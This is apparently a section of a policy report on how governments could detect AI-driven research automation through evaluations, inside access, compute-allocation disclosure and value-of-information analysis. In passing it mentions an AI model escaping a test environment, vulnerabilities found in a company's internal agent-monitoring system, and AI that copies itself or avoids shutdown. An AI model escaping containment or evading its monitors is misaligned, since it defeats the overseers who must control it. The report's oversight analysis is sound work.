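The government could use a cheap test to decide when to run an expensive one. Suppose, for illustration, that an automatic test has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 50%, and a study inside the company has the 70% sensitivity and 20% false-alarm rate used earlier. With the same prior and losses as before, the automatic test is worth 1.8 units by itself and the study 3.1. If the government runs the study only after the automatic test raises an alarm, and restricts only if both do, the combination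 is worth 3.5 units. The government would need to run the study in only 54% of cases.

Combining the tests works best if they make different mistakes. If every model that caused a false alarm in the inside study had already caused one in the automatic test, the combination would be worth only 2.6 units, less than the inside study alone. The inside study should therefore look at real work instead of giving the model more tasks like those in the automatic test.

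### What access from inside would add

METR's assessment of Anthropic, for example, estimated the pace of progress and also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model. But Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that such contributions could come soon. Both findings would have been hard to learn from a benchmark. The researchers' impressions may be wrong, but they concern the tasks for which outsiders have the fewest tests.

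Inside access can also reveal how well oversight works. METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found vulnerabilities in the July version. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI says it has fixed the ones that affected live systems, but METR has not verified this. A government that tested only the models would not have found these vulnerabilities.

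METR still gets only limited access. Lorica notes that at Anthropic, METR did not have unrestricted use of internal systems or unreleased models. Midway through the work, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. An evaluator that relies on voluntary access has little recourse when a company drops a check, but a government could give its evaluators a legal right to finish their checks.

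IFP wants CAISI to post its own staff inside the leading companies, where they could follow major research projects, internal deployments and attitudes to risk. The main advantage over occasional studies is speed. METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, and at the current pace, time horizons grow by about 60% over such a period. Resident staff could notice a change within days, and they would know whom to ask about it.

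Resident staff who work beside a company's researchers every day may also come to share their assumptions, or hope to be hired by the company. Moving staff between companies every year or two would reduce these risks, though with each move they would lose some of the knowledge that makes them useful.

### The price

IFP proposes a budget of at least $84 million a year for a CAISI with 184 staff. The America First Policy Institute, another think tank, has recommended between $50 million and $100 million. Congress set aside about $10 million for CAISI in the 2026 fiscal year, roughly an eighth of what IFP proposes. The UK institute reports funding of £66 million a year, close to IFP's figure.

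The most informative work would use only a small part of the larger budget. At 27 staff-weeks each, quarterly assessments like METR's at four companies would take about 430 staff-weeks a year, or roughly ten full-time people. At IFP's average of about $457,000 per position, those staff would cost less than $5 million a year.

This estimate is probably too low, because METR already had experienced staff and Anthropic gave METR free use of its models. CAISI would also have to compete with AI companies for qualified people, but it could probably afford a few studies inside the companies now if they gave it access. The larger budget would be more useful for developing new tests, covering other risks such as cyberattacks, and keeping enough experts on hand to respond to warning signs.

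### Who can be independent?

An evaluator that needs a company's permission has a reason to stay on good terms with it. METR took no payment from Anthropic, but it acknowledged that criticizing the company's redactions could affect its future access to AI companies. It also disclosed that a member of the assessment team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. These disclosures make METR's findings more credible, but they also show how small the pool of qualified people is.

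A government institute with a legal right of access would depend less on the companies' goodwill, but it would face political pressure. An administration might prefer a reassuring result if it wanted to avoid regulation, or an alarming one if it had promised a crackdown. IFP's plan complicates this further because CAISI would also hold contracts with the companies and could subsidize computing power for their safety teams. Separate offices for testing and funding would help, as would requiring the institute to publish its methods before the results are known.

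Evaluators also depend on what employees feel free to tell them. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". It said an investigation found they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak says he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's communication about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

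Outsiders can't tell from these statements which account is right. A company may have good reasons to control sensitive information, and a researcher may believe that an evaluator needs it. But if employees think that talking to an evaluator could get them fired, they will say less, whatever the reason for these dismissals. They would hold back most on the most worrying information, which is also likely to be the most sensitive.

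A government could reduce the uncertainty by setting out in law what employees may tell its evaluators and requiring the evaluators to keep trade secrets confidential. Companies would then know their secrets were legally protected, and employees would know which questions they could answer.

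## What would compute disclosure tell it?

Automated researchers and the experiments they design both run on chips, so a government that knew how a company used its chips could see signs of research automation that tests and staff surveys might miss. Companies guard this information closely. The check that Anthropic dropped during METR's assessment concerned part of this information.

A government could ask for three kinds of figures about computing power, or compute:

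- Chip holdings: how many AI chips a company owns or rents.
- Training-run size: how many operations went into training a model.
- Allocation: how the company divides its compute among training, experiments, its own AI agents and its customers.

Chip holdings show who could run a large number of automated researchers, and training-run size is a rough guide to a model's likely capability. Neither shows whether AI is doing the research. How a company allocates its compute comes much closer to showing this. Chan and colleagues suggest comparing the compute that runs a company's internal AI agents with the compute that serves its customers. If both grow together, the company may just be getting bigger, but if internal use grows faster, automation is a likely reason.

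Toner and colleagues propose comparing the compute used for experiments designed mainly by people with the compute used for those designed mainly by AI. This comparison would help show how far a company's leaders trust AI to choose what to try.

A simpler measure is compute's share of research spending, which Chan and colleagues call the capital share. It should rise as AI replaces staff, but it can rise only a little at a company that already spends most of its research budget on compute.

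### Two companies with the same chips

Suppose companies A and B each have as much computing power as a million Nvidia H100 chips, a common unit for measuring compute. Each spends $9 billion a year on research compute and $1 billion on research staff and other costs. In the first year, they use their compute the same way. In the second, A changes nothing and B has AI do more of its research.

| Use of compute | A in both years, B in the first | B in the second year |
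|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 50% | 50% |
| Final training run | 5% | 5% |
| Running AI research agents | 5% | 15% |
| Experiments designed by people | 36% | 10% |
| Experiments designed by AI | 4% | 20% |

These numbers are invented, but the even split between research and customers matches Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI in 2025. Here is what a government would see in the second year under different disclosure rules:

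| Disclosed figure | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Chip holdings | 1 million | 1 million |
| Size of the final training run | About 5 × 10^26 operations | About 5 × 10^26 operations |
| Capital share | 90% | 90% |
| Split between research and customers | 50/50 | 50/50 |
| Agents' compute relative to customers' | 10% | 30% |
| AI-designed experiments relative to human-designed ones | 0.11 | 2 |

Only the last two rows distinguish the companies. A rule that required just the split between research and customers would not show the change, because all of it happened within research. The capital share would not show it either, unless B began to cut staff. Even if B halved its staff and other costs, its capital share would rise only to 95%.

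The last two rows don't show whether B is making faster progress, since its agents could be running thousands of poor experiments. A government would learn more by also tracking how quickly B reduces the compute needed for a given result. If those efficiency gains sped up as AI took over the experiments, an explosion would become more likely, while a slowdown would make B look more like the fizzle.

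Unrelated changes can also affect both ratios. If B had bought more chips and tripled the compute serving its customers, its agents' compute would have stayed at 10% of its customers' despite the automation. A discovery that reduced the compute needed for human-designed experiments would raise the other ratio even if AI designed no more experiments.

Allocation figures could also help with oversight. In August, OpenAI estimated that monitoring its models took roughly 20% as much compute as the models' own work, though the figure varied widely between kinds of work, according to the newsletter The Rundown AI. If B had started at that level and tripled its agents' compute without adding monitoring, the figure would have fallen to about 7%. More efficient monitoring could explain part of such a fall, but officials would have good reason to ask why it happened.

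Chan and colleagues rate allocation data as highly sensitive, because it reveals a company's resources and how productively it uses them. The industry-wide totals they suggest would protect secrets but lose a lot of information. For A and B together, the ratio of AI-designed to human-designed experiments would be about 0.5, so officials could not tell that one company had gone from 0.11 to 2. It makes sense to publish totals, but the government needs each company's figures.

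### What the United States tried

The first US attempt at compute disclosure focused on chip holdings and the size of training runs. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations for training a model, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Anyone with a large computing cluster would also have to report its existence, location and total computing power, according to DCD's *Biden AI executive order says companies will have to report large compute*.

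In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly (Federal Register, 2024). It covered training runs above 10^26 operations, as well as clusters with fast internal networks and a theoretical peak above 10^20 operations per second (about 100,000 H100s). Companies would also have reported their plans for the next six months. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) likewise recommended telling governments about upcoming training runs. A plan gives officials more time to respond than a report on a finished model.

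After each notification, BIS would have asked about training, security, safety tests and who held the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The required topics did not include compute allocation, though BIS could have added it.

BIS expected the rule to cover at most 15 companies and to take them 5,000 hours a year in total, or about 330 hours each if all 15 reported. Even at an assumed $200 an hour, reporting would have cost them only $1 million a year combined. That estimate leaves out the time officials would have spent reading the reports, and allocation figures would have cost more to compile.

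The rule never took effect, and President Donald Trump revoked the executive order on January 20, 2025. By then BIS had carried out one mandatory survey, sent on January 26, 2024 to companies it had identified as developing or planning powerful models. The answers are confidential, and outsiders can't tell whether they influenced any decision. In its Federal Register notice, BIS did not give the number of replies. It did say that the 10^26 threshold was above all or virtually all models then in use, so the answers probably revealed more about plans than about finished models of that size.

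Omaar (2024), in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, objected to computing thresholds. OpenAI's next models illustrated one weakness of such thresholds. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)*, GPT-5's final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, even though OpenAI's spending on research compute was projected to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. An official who tracked only training runs would have seen compute use fall while the company's research was expanding rapidly.

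Final training runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that the share of research compute spending was 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, both Chinese companies, over slightly later periods. A disclosure rule covering only final runs would therefore have missed at least three-quarters of the spending at each of the three companies, including the experiments that AI might take over.

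### The rules in 2026

No US law, including California's SB 53, requires companies to report how they allocate compute. The most prominent federal transparency bill is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced in July. The sponsors' summary, as reported in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), lists model documentation, risk frameworks, audits, incident reports and risk assessments, but not compute allocation. Congress has also been slow to act. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by mid-September.

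Two proposals do cover allocation. The quarterly filings ARI proposes would include the share of compute that goes to autonomous work. IFP argues that the public interest outweighs commercial sensitivity, and wants companies to publish a full breakdown of their compute use and the ratio of AI-designed to human-designed experiments, but it opposes a legal mandate. IFP may be right about the public interest, but voluntary publication is likely to remain patchy because companies bear the commercial harm while the public gets most of the benefit. Requiring companies to report confidentially to the government would be easier to justify and would produce better information.

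Such a duty might not need a new law. BIS based its 2024 proposal on the Defense Production Act, which lets the president require information from industry for national defense. Toner and colleagues name the same act as a way to obtain private disclosures about research automation. To get allocation figures, an administration could start with a survey like the one in 2024.

The European Union's AI Act requires more disclosure about training runs than US law does. Developers of general-purpose models must document the compute they used for training, and must notify the European Commission if a model's training passes 10^25 operations. This threshold is a tenth of the one in SB 53, so it covers more models. But these figures concern training, and would look the same for A and B.

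### What compute figures miss

The main advantage of disclosing compute is that compute is physical and therefore hard to hide. Chips come from a few suppliers, fill large buildings and use a lot of electricity. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI's computing fleet grew from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts two years later, enough to power roughly 1.5 million American homes. To hide a tenth of that fleet, a company would have to conceal the electricity use of a small city.

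But compute is only an input to research, and its link to results keeps changing. If software becomes three times as efficient each year, which is within the range of estimates given earlier, a model that took 10^26 operations to train in October 2023 would take about 4 × 10^24 three years later. A fixed threshold would no longer cover it. Regulators could lower the threshold regularly, but each reduction would also cover more companies whose models were far behind the leaders.

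Counts of chips or the operations they can perform can also understate how many automated researchers a company could run. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while compute capacity grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of compute could therefore support about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier.

The choice of unit affects allocation figures too. Denain and Wu point out that experiments often use chips less efficiently than final training runs, because of failed jobs, debugging and waiting. A breakdown by spending would therefore give experiments a larger share than a breakdown by operations. A government could require every company to report in chip-hours, which are easy to audit.

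OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, so a register of owners would mostly list their cloud providers rather than the companies themselves. Companies can also rent more capacity quickly, since much of the world's AI compute is still outside the top laboratories (Epoch AI, *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*). SpaceX, for example, now rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google. A useful register would have to record the main users of each large cluster as well as its owner.

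The 2024 proposal could also have missed compute spread across several sites. Training a very large model usually needs many chips on one fast network, but AI agents and small experiments can run on separate clusters. A company with ten unconnected clusters of 50,000 H100s each would have had half a million chips, but no cluster large enough to report. Adding up each company's chips across all sites would close this gap.

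Foreign companies would be harder to cover. The proposal applied to American companies, including their foreign branches, and to anyone located in the United States. It would not have applied to a Chinese developer using chips in China or a third country.

### Which figures could outsiders check?

Chip holdings are the easiest part of a compute disclosure to check. Officials could compare a company's report with chip sales, electricity use and cloud contracts. Public information alone gives only rough estimates. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million. Its range for Google DeepMind is wider, at 1.0 to 2.5 million, because outsiders don't know how Google divides its chips between the laboratory and the rest of the company. A government with access to sales records and contracts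 should be able to make much more precise estimates. Rented chips are easier to check because the cloud provider keeps its own records of what the customer used.

Training-run size is harder to check. Outsiders can estimate it when developers publish enough technical detail. But Chan and colleagues note that in 2024 many leading companies stopped disclosing how much compute they used for pre-training, usually the largest stage. An auditor could compare the reported size with the number of chips reserved for the run and how long it lasted.

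Outsiders can partly check how a company splits its compute between research and customers. Sales and usage records put limits on how much compute customers could have used, and the rest must have gone to research or stood idle. MiniMax and Z.ai also disclosed their spending on research compute in financial filings when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Denain and Wu call such filings their best source so far and hope for similar figures from OpenAI, SpaceX and Anthropic when those companies go public.

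No outside record shows whether a person or an AI designed an experiment, so a government would depend on the company's own reports for this figure, the most informative of all. A company worried about restrictions could call an experiment human-designed because an employee had approved it, even if AI had proposed it and planned every step. Regulators would need a firm definition of "human-designed", perhaps based on who first proposed the experiment and whether anyone changed it substantially.

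Chan and colleagues suggest software that automatically labels each job sent to a computing cluster. An auditor could then draw a random sample of jobs, read their records and see how often the labels were right. If AI had designed two-thirds of B's experiments and B reported only a tenth, an auditor who could see the original records would almost certainly find the discrepancy with a sample of 100. The sampling should favor large jobs, because a few of them could account for most of the compute.

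This kind of audit depends on legal access, which the US government lacks in other countries. IFP therefore recommends developing technology to verify how chips are used, including test facilities and a fully verifiable data center. Until such tools exist, American officials could estimate how much compute a Chinese company has, but would have to rely mainly on intelligence to learn how much of its research is automated by AI.

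## How can the value be estimated when the probabilities are disputed?

Nobody has measured the sensitivity or false-alarm rate of a reporting rule, a government test or a compute register as a signal of dangerous self-acceleration. Well-informed people also disagree widely about the prior probability of such acceleration. A government can still estimate what these signals are worth if it treats each number as a range and checks which disagreements change the answer.

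### A procedure

1. List the options the government would seriously consider, such as carrying on, a pacing rule or a pause, and when it would have to choose.
2. Ask several advisers separately how likely the danger is, and how much each option would lose if it were real and if it were not.
3. Estimate how often each signal would sound in both cases.
4. Simulate the decision many times with and without the signal. The difference in average loss is the expected value of sample information (EVSI).
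5. Subtract the full cost of the measure, on the same scale as the losses.
6. Change every input, alone and in combination, and note where the answer changes.

Officials may find it hard to put a number on the losses from a catastrophe. It is easier to ask them how likely the danger would have to be before they supported a pause. An official who answers 12.5% implies the same seven-to-one ratio of losses as in the worked example.

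Error rates are harder to estimate because there have been no past intelligence explosions. Officials can get a rough false-alarm rate by checking how often an indicator would have raised an alarm in years that turned out to be safe. To estimate sensitivity, the share of explosions the indicator would catch, they need expert judgment or a model. In Tadepalli's simulations, for example, an alarm that sounded only for the fifth of runs with the fastest efficiency progress would catch about 35% of explosions and have a false-alarm rate of about 6%. The accuracy of these rates depends on the accuracy of the model.

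In each round of the simulation, a computer randomly draws whether the danger is real, using the prior, and then whether the signal sounds, using the error rates. It calculates the posterior, selects the option with the smaller expected loss and records the actual loss. With the numbers from the worked example, 100,000 rounds would give an average loss within about 0.1 of the exact answer of 6.9 units. The formula is quicker for a case this simple, but simulation also works with dozens of unknowns and many possible results.

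The last step shows how much the dispute about the prior matters. Here is the value of the signal with 70% sensitivity and a 20% false-alarm rate, with the losses unchanged:

| Prior | Best choice without the signal | EVSI |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | Carry on | 0 |
| 5% | Carry on | 0.55 |
| 10% | Carry on | 3.1 |
| 12.5% | Either | 4.4 |
| 18% | Restrict | 2.8 |
| 30% | Restrict | 0 |

The signal is worthless to anyone whose prior is below about 4% or above about 28%, because neither result would change their choice. If it cost one unit, it would be worth buying for anyone with a prior between about 6% and 24%. Advisers whose priors differ by a factor of four could therefore agree to buy it.

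Suppose the advisers disagree by more than that, with one putting the danger at 2% and the other at 18%, and the government trusts them equally. Its own prior is then 10%, and the signal is worth 3.1 units to it, more than to either adviser. The first adviser would carry on whatever the signal showed, and the second already favors restricting. The government is less sure what to do than either of them, so it has more to gain from evidence.

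Changing one input at a time can make a signal look more robust than it is. At a 10% prior, this signal keeps some value until its sensitivity falls to 26%, or until its false-alarm rate rises to 54%. But with a sensitivity of 50% and a false-alarm rate of 40%, both well within those limits, it would have no value.

### Precedents in medicine and climate policy

Health economists use this method to decide whether a clinical trial is worth running and how many patients it should enroll. They model the costs and health effects of each treatment, and use existing evidence to give every uncertain quantity a range of plausible values. They then simulate the results of a trial of a given size, update the model and see which treatment now looks best. The EVSI for one patient is the average improvement over today's best choice across many simulated trials. They multiply this by the number of future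 patients the decision will affect.

Subtracting the cost of the trial from the expected value of its information gives what Jackson and colleagues call the expected net benefit of sampling. The analysts calculate this for different trial sizes and choose the size with the highest net benefit. A larger trial always gives more information, but beyond some point the extra patients cost more than the extra information is worth.

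This calculation can take a lot of computing, because each simulated trial may need its own simulation to update the expectations. With 10,000 trials and 10,000 runs for each, the model would have to run 100 million times. Jackson and colleagues describe a shortcut that runs the model once for each set of plausible values, then uses regression to estimate how the expected benefit of each treatment depends on the trial's results.

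A government studying AI could copy most of this, but its inputs would be much weaker. Statisticians can calculate how precise a trial of 500 patients is likely to be, but they have no similar theory for the error rates of a quarterly report on research automation.

Climate policy is a closer precedent because it involves a single, long-lasting and heavily disputed decision. In *What is the Value of Scientific Knowledge?*, Nordhaus and Popp (1997) used a probabilistic model of the economics of global warming to estimate the value of resolving the main uncertainties sooner. They put it at $1 billion to $2 billion for each year by which the knowledge arrived earlier. Their working paper (Nordhaus and Popp, 1996) had used the same model and given a range of $1.5 billion to $2 billion.

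Their ranking of the unknowns may be more useful than the total. Two of them, the damage from climate change and the cost of cutting emissions, accounted for 75% of the value of better knowledge. The equivalents for AI are how much harm dangerous self-acceleration would do and how much a pause would cost. Reporting, evaluations and compute disclosure would mostly help establish whether self-acceleration is happening, and would provide little information about the cost of a pause. A government could study that cost now, without any new powers over AI companies.

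### Which questions would change forecasters' minds?

The Forecasting Research Institute has tried to measure the value of information about AI risk directly. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts on AI or existential risk and three "superforecasters", generalists with excellent records of prediction. They asked each person which plausible events would most change their estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. They turned the answers into 75 precise questions.

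Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was, and how likely extinction would be if it happened and if it did not. Call the event c and extinction U. McCaslin and colleagues measure how far an answer moves a forecaster from an old probability p to a new one q with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions:

D(q, p) = q × ln(q / p) + (1 − q) × ln((1 − q) / (1 − p))

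The value of a question is the average of this movement over its two possible answers:

value = P(c) × D(P(U | c), P(U)) + P(not c) × D(P(U | not c), P(U))

A dramatic event that almost certainly won't happen therefore scores low. So does a likely event that would barely change the forecast.

Someone who is nearly certain already can't expect to learn much from any question. To compare people fairly, McCaslin and colleagues divide by the most the person could learn, which is the value of being told for certain whether U will happen. This maximum is the entropy of the forecast:

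maximum = −P(U) × ln P(U) − (1 − P(U)) × ln(1 − P(U))

Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of catastrophe at 1%. She thinks a certain event has a 20% chance of happening, and that her estimate would rise to 3.37% if it happened and fall to 0.41% if it didn't. The question of whether it will happen scores about 9.5% of the maximum. Her answers also imply that, as a warning of catastrophe, the event has a sensitivity of about 67% and a false-alarm rate of about 20%. These rates are very close to those of the signal in the worked example.

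McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 of their questions with the 10 most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites. These are some of the average scores:

| Question | Source | Share of maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI cause large-scale deaths, with an ineffectual response? | Interviews | 6.34% |
| Will AI systems seriously restrict many people's money, votes or movement by 2030? | Interviews | 3.55% |
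| How much revenue will deep learning earn? | Interviews | 1.68% |
| Will work on aligning superintelligence succeed? | Websites | 0.28% |
| Will there be restrictions on computing power? | Websites | 0.13% |

Nine of the 13 questions from the interviews scored higher than every question from the websites. Among questions that would be settled by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as those from the websites. Among questions that would be settled later, they were eleven times as informative, but the difference was not statistically significant. The exact scores deserve little weight because they come from eight forecasters making quick judgments about very small probabilities. Still, the study suggests that the AI questions people most like to forecast are poor guides to what a government should measure.

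The top question also shows a problem with choosing measures this way. A government that waited to see whether AI caused large-scale deaths would get its evidence far too late.

### Two camps with different questions

In a second project by the institute, 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 skeptics spent eight weeks in April and May 2023 studying the subject, talking to each other and looking for questions that would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) reports that the concerned group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the skeptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Rosenberg and Karger (2025) published the work in the journal *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*.

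The concerned group and the skeptics could summarize each other's arguments well, but they mostly found different questions informative. The concerned group wanted to know how well research on aligning AI with human intentions would go, while the skeptics cared more about lethal technologies and real demonstrations of AI seeking power. Near-term economic effects and many measures of AI capability would not have changed either group's views much.

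One of the best shared questions was whether METR or a similar evaluator would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For a typical pair from opposite camps, learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. The participants made these forecasts long before OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment in July 2026, so they might answer differently now.

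Longer discussion might not help much either. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier tournament in which specialists and superforecasters argued for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments, and neither side materially changed the other's view.

A government that waits for the experts to agree may therefore wait a long time, but it may not need them to agree, because two people with very different probabilities can be on the same side of a decision threshold. One of the skeptics thought that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying should lead to the same policy as a 25% chance, because both were far too high.

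### Changing beliefs or improving decisions

The institute's score, which it calls the "value of information", measures how much people expect their beliefs to change. It doesn't include options or losses, so it can't show whether that change would improve a decision. Jackson and colleagues similarly value new data on HIV in London by how much more precise it would make an estimate. That is reasonable when the purpose is to estimate a number, but a government choosing whether to restrict AI also needs to know whether the information would improve its decision.

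Here are the institute's score and the EVSI for the three signals used in earlier examples, all with a 10% prior. The losses are as before, except for the loss from carrying on when the danger is real:

| Signal | Institute's score | EVSI if that loss is 100 | If it is 200 | If it is 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% sensitivity, 20% false alarms | 15.7% | 3.1 | 2.1 | 0 |
| 95% sensitivity, 50% false alarms | 14.0% | 2.15 | 3.65 | 3.15 |
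| 50% sensitivity, 45% false alarms | 0.14% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The 70% signal has the highest score throughout because the score ignores losses. But when the loss is 300, the government should restrict whether or not the 70% signal appears, so the signal has no value even though it changes beliefs as much as before.

The score is also limited as a guide to policy because a forecast of extinction already includes a guess about how governments will respond. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary was surprised that experts thought an early AI disaster would make extinction more than twice as likely, because a disaster might also frighten governments into acting. The institute replied that only four to six experts had answered each question, and that this disaster, in which AI systems restrict people's rights, might not provoke a strong reaction. In its other project, the concerned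 group expected a series of deadly or very destructive incidents to lower the risk, largely because people would respond.

An event could therefore be strong evidence of danger but hardly change the forecast if the forecaster expected governments to respond well. To avoid this, a government should ask its advisers to estimate how much harm they would expect after each possible signal if it carried on as before, and how much if it imposed restrictions.

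The institute's scores are still useful for making a shortlist. A signal that would not change anyone's beliefs can't improve a decision, and checking for this takes less work than working out all the losses.

### Combining several signals

A government would probably adopt more than one early measure. Suppose each provides a signal with 70% sensitivity and a 20% false-alarm rate, and that their errors are independent, so a mistake in one makes a mistake in another no more likely. The last column subtracts an invented price of half a unit per signal:

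| Independent signals | EVSI | Net value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1 | 2.6 |
| 2 | 3.13 | 2.13 |
| 3 | 4.55 | 3.05 |
| 4 | 4.79 | 2.79 |
| 5 | 5.34 | 2.84 |

The second signal adds almost nothing. If only one of the two signals sounds an alarm, the probability of danger is 12.7%, just above the 12.5% threshold, so the government restricts. When that alarm comes from the first signal, the government would have restricted without the second. When it comes from the second, the government changes its decision, but the probability is so close to the threshold that the change gains hardly anything.

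A third signal breaks the tie when the first two disagree. The probability of danger is 34% if two of the three signals raise an alarm and 5% if only one does, so the government can follow the majority with some confidence. This is why three signals are worth almost 1.5 times as much as one.

Officials who assessed the measures one at a time could easily miss this. After adopting the first, they would find that a second added only 0.03 units, reject it and never consider a third. The second and third together add 1.45 units, so officials should assess whole packages as well as single measures. Moving the threshold would change the exact pattern but not the need to assess packages.

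The value of the signals also depends on the rule for acting on them. If a law triggered restrictions only when all three sounded, the signals would be worth 2.33 units. If any one were enough, they would be worth 2.42. Both values are lower than that of a single signal, because the first rule misses too many real dangers and the second triggers restrictions on too many false alarms.

All these figures assume that the measures' errors are independent. If three measures repeat the same company data, either all of them will give a warning or none will. The posterior probabilities are then the same as with one measure, so the three together are still worth 3.1 units. If there were an even chance that the measures were copies, and the government couldn't tell whether they were, the three would be worth about 3.8 units.

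A government that mistook copies for independent evidence would also be far too confident. After three alarms, it would estimate the danger at 83% instead of 28%. Both figures are above a 12.5% threshold for restriction, so the mistake would do no harm there, but it could wrongly trigger a harsher measure with a threshold of 50%. After three silences, the government would estimate the danger at 0.6% instead of 4%.

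Reporting, evaluation and compute disclosure could easily fail together. If a company concealed its best internal model, its report would omit the model, officials would test a weaker one, and the hidden model's compute might be labelled as a harmless use. A government should therefore use different sources where it can, such as company records for reporting, its own tasks for evaluation and cloud providers' records for compute. Adding a less accurate measure from an independent source may provide more information than adding a more accurate one that relies on the company's figures.

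McCaslin and colleagues point out that scores for single questions can't show how much a combination of questions is worth. They asked their forecasters about combinations of four questions, including how likely each combination of answers was and how likely extinction would be if it occurred. A government could similarly ask its advisers how often two measures would be wrong at the same time.

### How high would the stakes have to be?

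To compare the value of a signal with its price, a government has to convert units of loss into dollars. It can avoid choosing a conversion rate by calculating how much a unit of loss would have to be worth for the measure to pay for itself.

IFP wants CAISI to receive $84 million a year. If one year's funding buys one signal worth 3.1 units, the signal repays its cost when a unit is worth more than about $27 million ($84 million / 3.1). The worst outcome in the example loses 100 units, so it would have to be at least as bad as losing about $2.7 billion, which is less than a third of what OpenAI was expected to spend on research compute in 2025.

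Less favorable assumptions raise the bar:

| Assumption | EVSI | Total cost | Worst loss needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the example | 3.1 | $84 million | $2.7 billion |
| Companies suppress half of the true alarms | 0.65 | $84 million | $13 billion |
| The government pays for five years before it has to decide | 3.1 | $420 million | $14 billion |
| There is a 95% chance that the signal is never used | 0.155 | $84 million | $54 billion |

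All of these losses are small relative to a change that people seriously compare with an industrial revolution, so the cost of a good evaluation office is probably not the main obstacle. The estimate leaves out costs to companies, but it also leaves out the value of the office's other work.

The conversion to dollars assumes that the losses keep the same proportions. At the $2.7 billion break-even point, for example, a needless restriction would cost only about $270 million. A real pause could cost far more, and if the other losses grew with it, the signal would be more valuable. But a critic who thinks a needless restriction would lose 30 units instead of 10 would not restrict even after an alarm, so for that critic the signal is worth nothing, whatever the dollar value of a unit.

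### Can the stakes be too large to need a calculation?

Winter and Bullock argue in *Radical Optionality* that governments shouldn't worry much about what preparation costs. If AI could change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, they reason, almost anything that slightly improves the odds of a good outcome is worth the money. They think even a 5% chance that a measure helped would repay its cost a thousand times over. In a preview, they called the amount worth spending "almost unlimited", counting effort and political capital as well as money. The published version, as Import AI quotes it, has "extraordinary" instead.

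They are probably right about money, as the last row of the break-even table suggests. But a signal that wouldn't change the decision has no value, however high the stakes. Information can even lose its value if the possible harm grows and the possible benefit doesn't. In the worked example, the 70% signal is worth most when carrying on with a real danger would lose 120 units. Once that loss reaches 270, the signal is worthless, because the government should impose restrictions whichever signal it receives. Winter and Bullock largely avoid this problem because they doubt that the possible harm from AI is greater than the possible benefit. If both are enormous and the decision is close, information is very valuable.

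Their 95% example also leaves out the chance that a measure does harm. If a measure had a 5% chance of helping and a 5% chance of doing equal harm, its expected benefit would be zero however high the stakes were. They limit their argument to measures that seem likely to do more good than harm, but a government often can't identify those measures without estimating error rates and losses.

The strongest reply is that governments also have limited political attention and expert staff, and can't easily buy more of either. Winter and Bullock themselves note that Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023, and that governments struggle to hire AI experts because companies can pay many times as much. An official who spends a year setting up a weak reporting rule can't spend that year on a better evaluation program. Even with unlimited money, the government would still have to decide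 which measure to pursue first.

Public trust is also limited. Because most alarms in the example are false, a government that acted on several of them might have no support when the danger was real. Companies and voters may also worry about how officials will use new powers. Winter and Bullock describe the measures they recommend as hard to abuse, but Jack Clark, who writes Import AI and works at Anthropic, replies that a determined government can stretch a power well beyond what its drafters imagined. Bullock (2026) concedes that he can't promise there will be no abuse. Time is also limited, because evidence that arrives after the decision can't inform it.

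These limits make it more important to compare measures. Suppose Congress has time for only one AI bill. A bill with a single early measure would be worth 3.1 units if it passed, and a package of three independent measures would be worth 4.55. Ignoring their other costs, the package is the better choice if it is at least 68% as likely to pass as the single measure.

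## When is more evidence not worth the delay?

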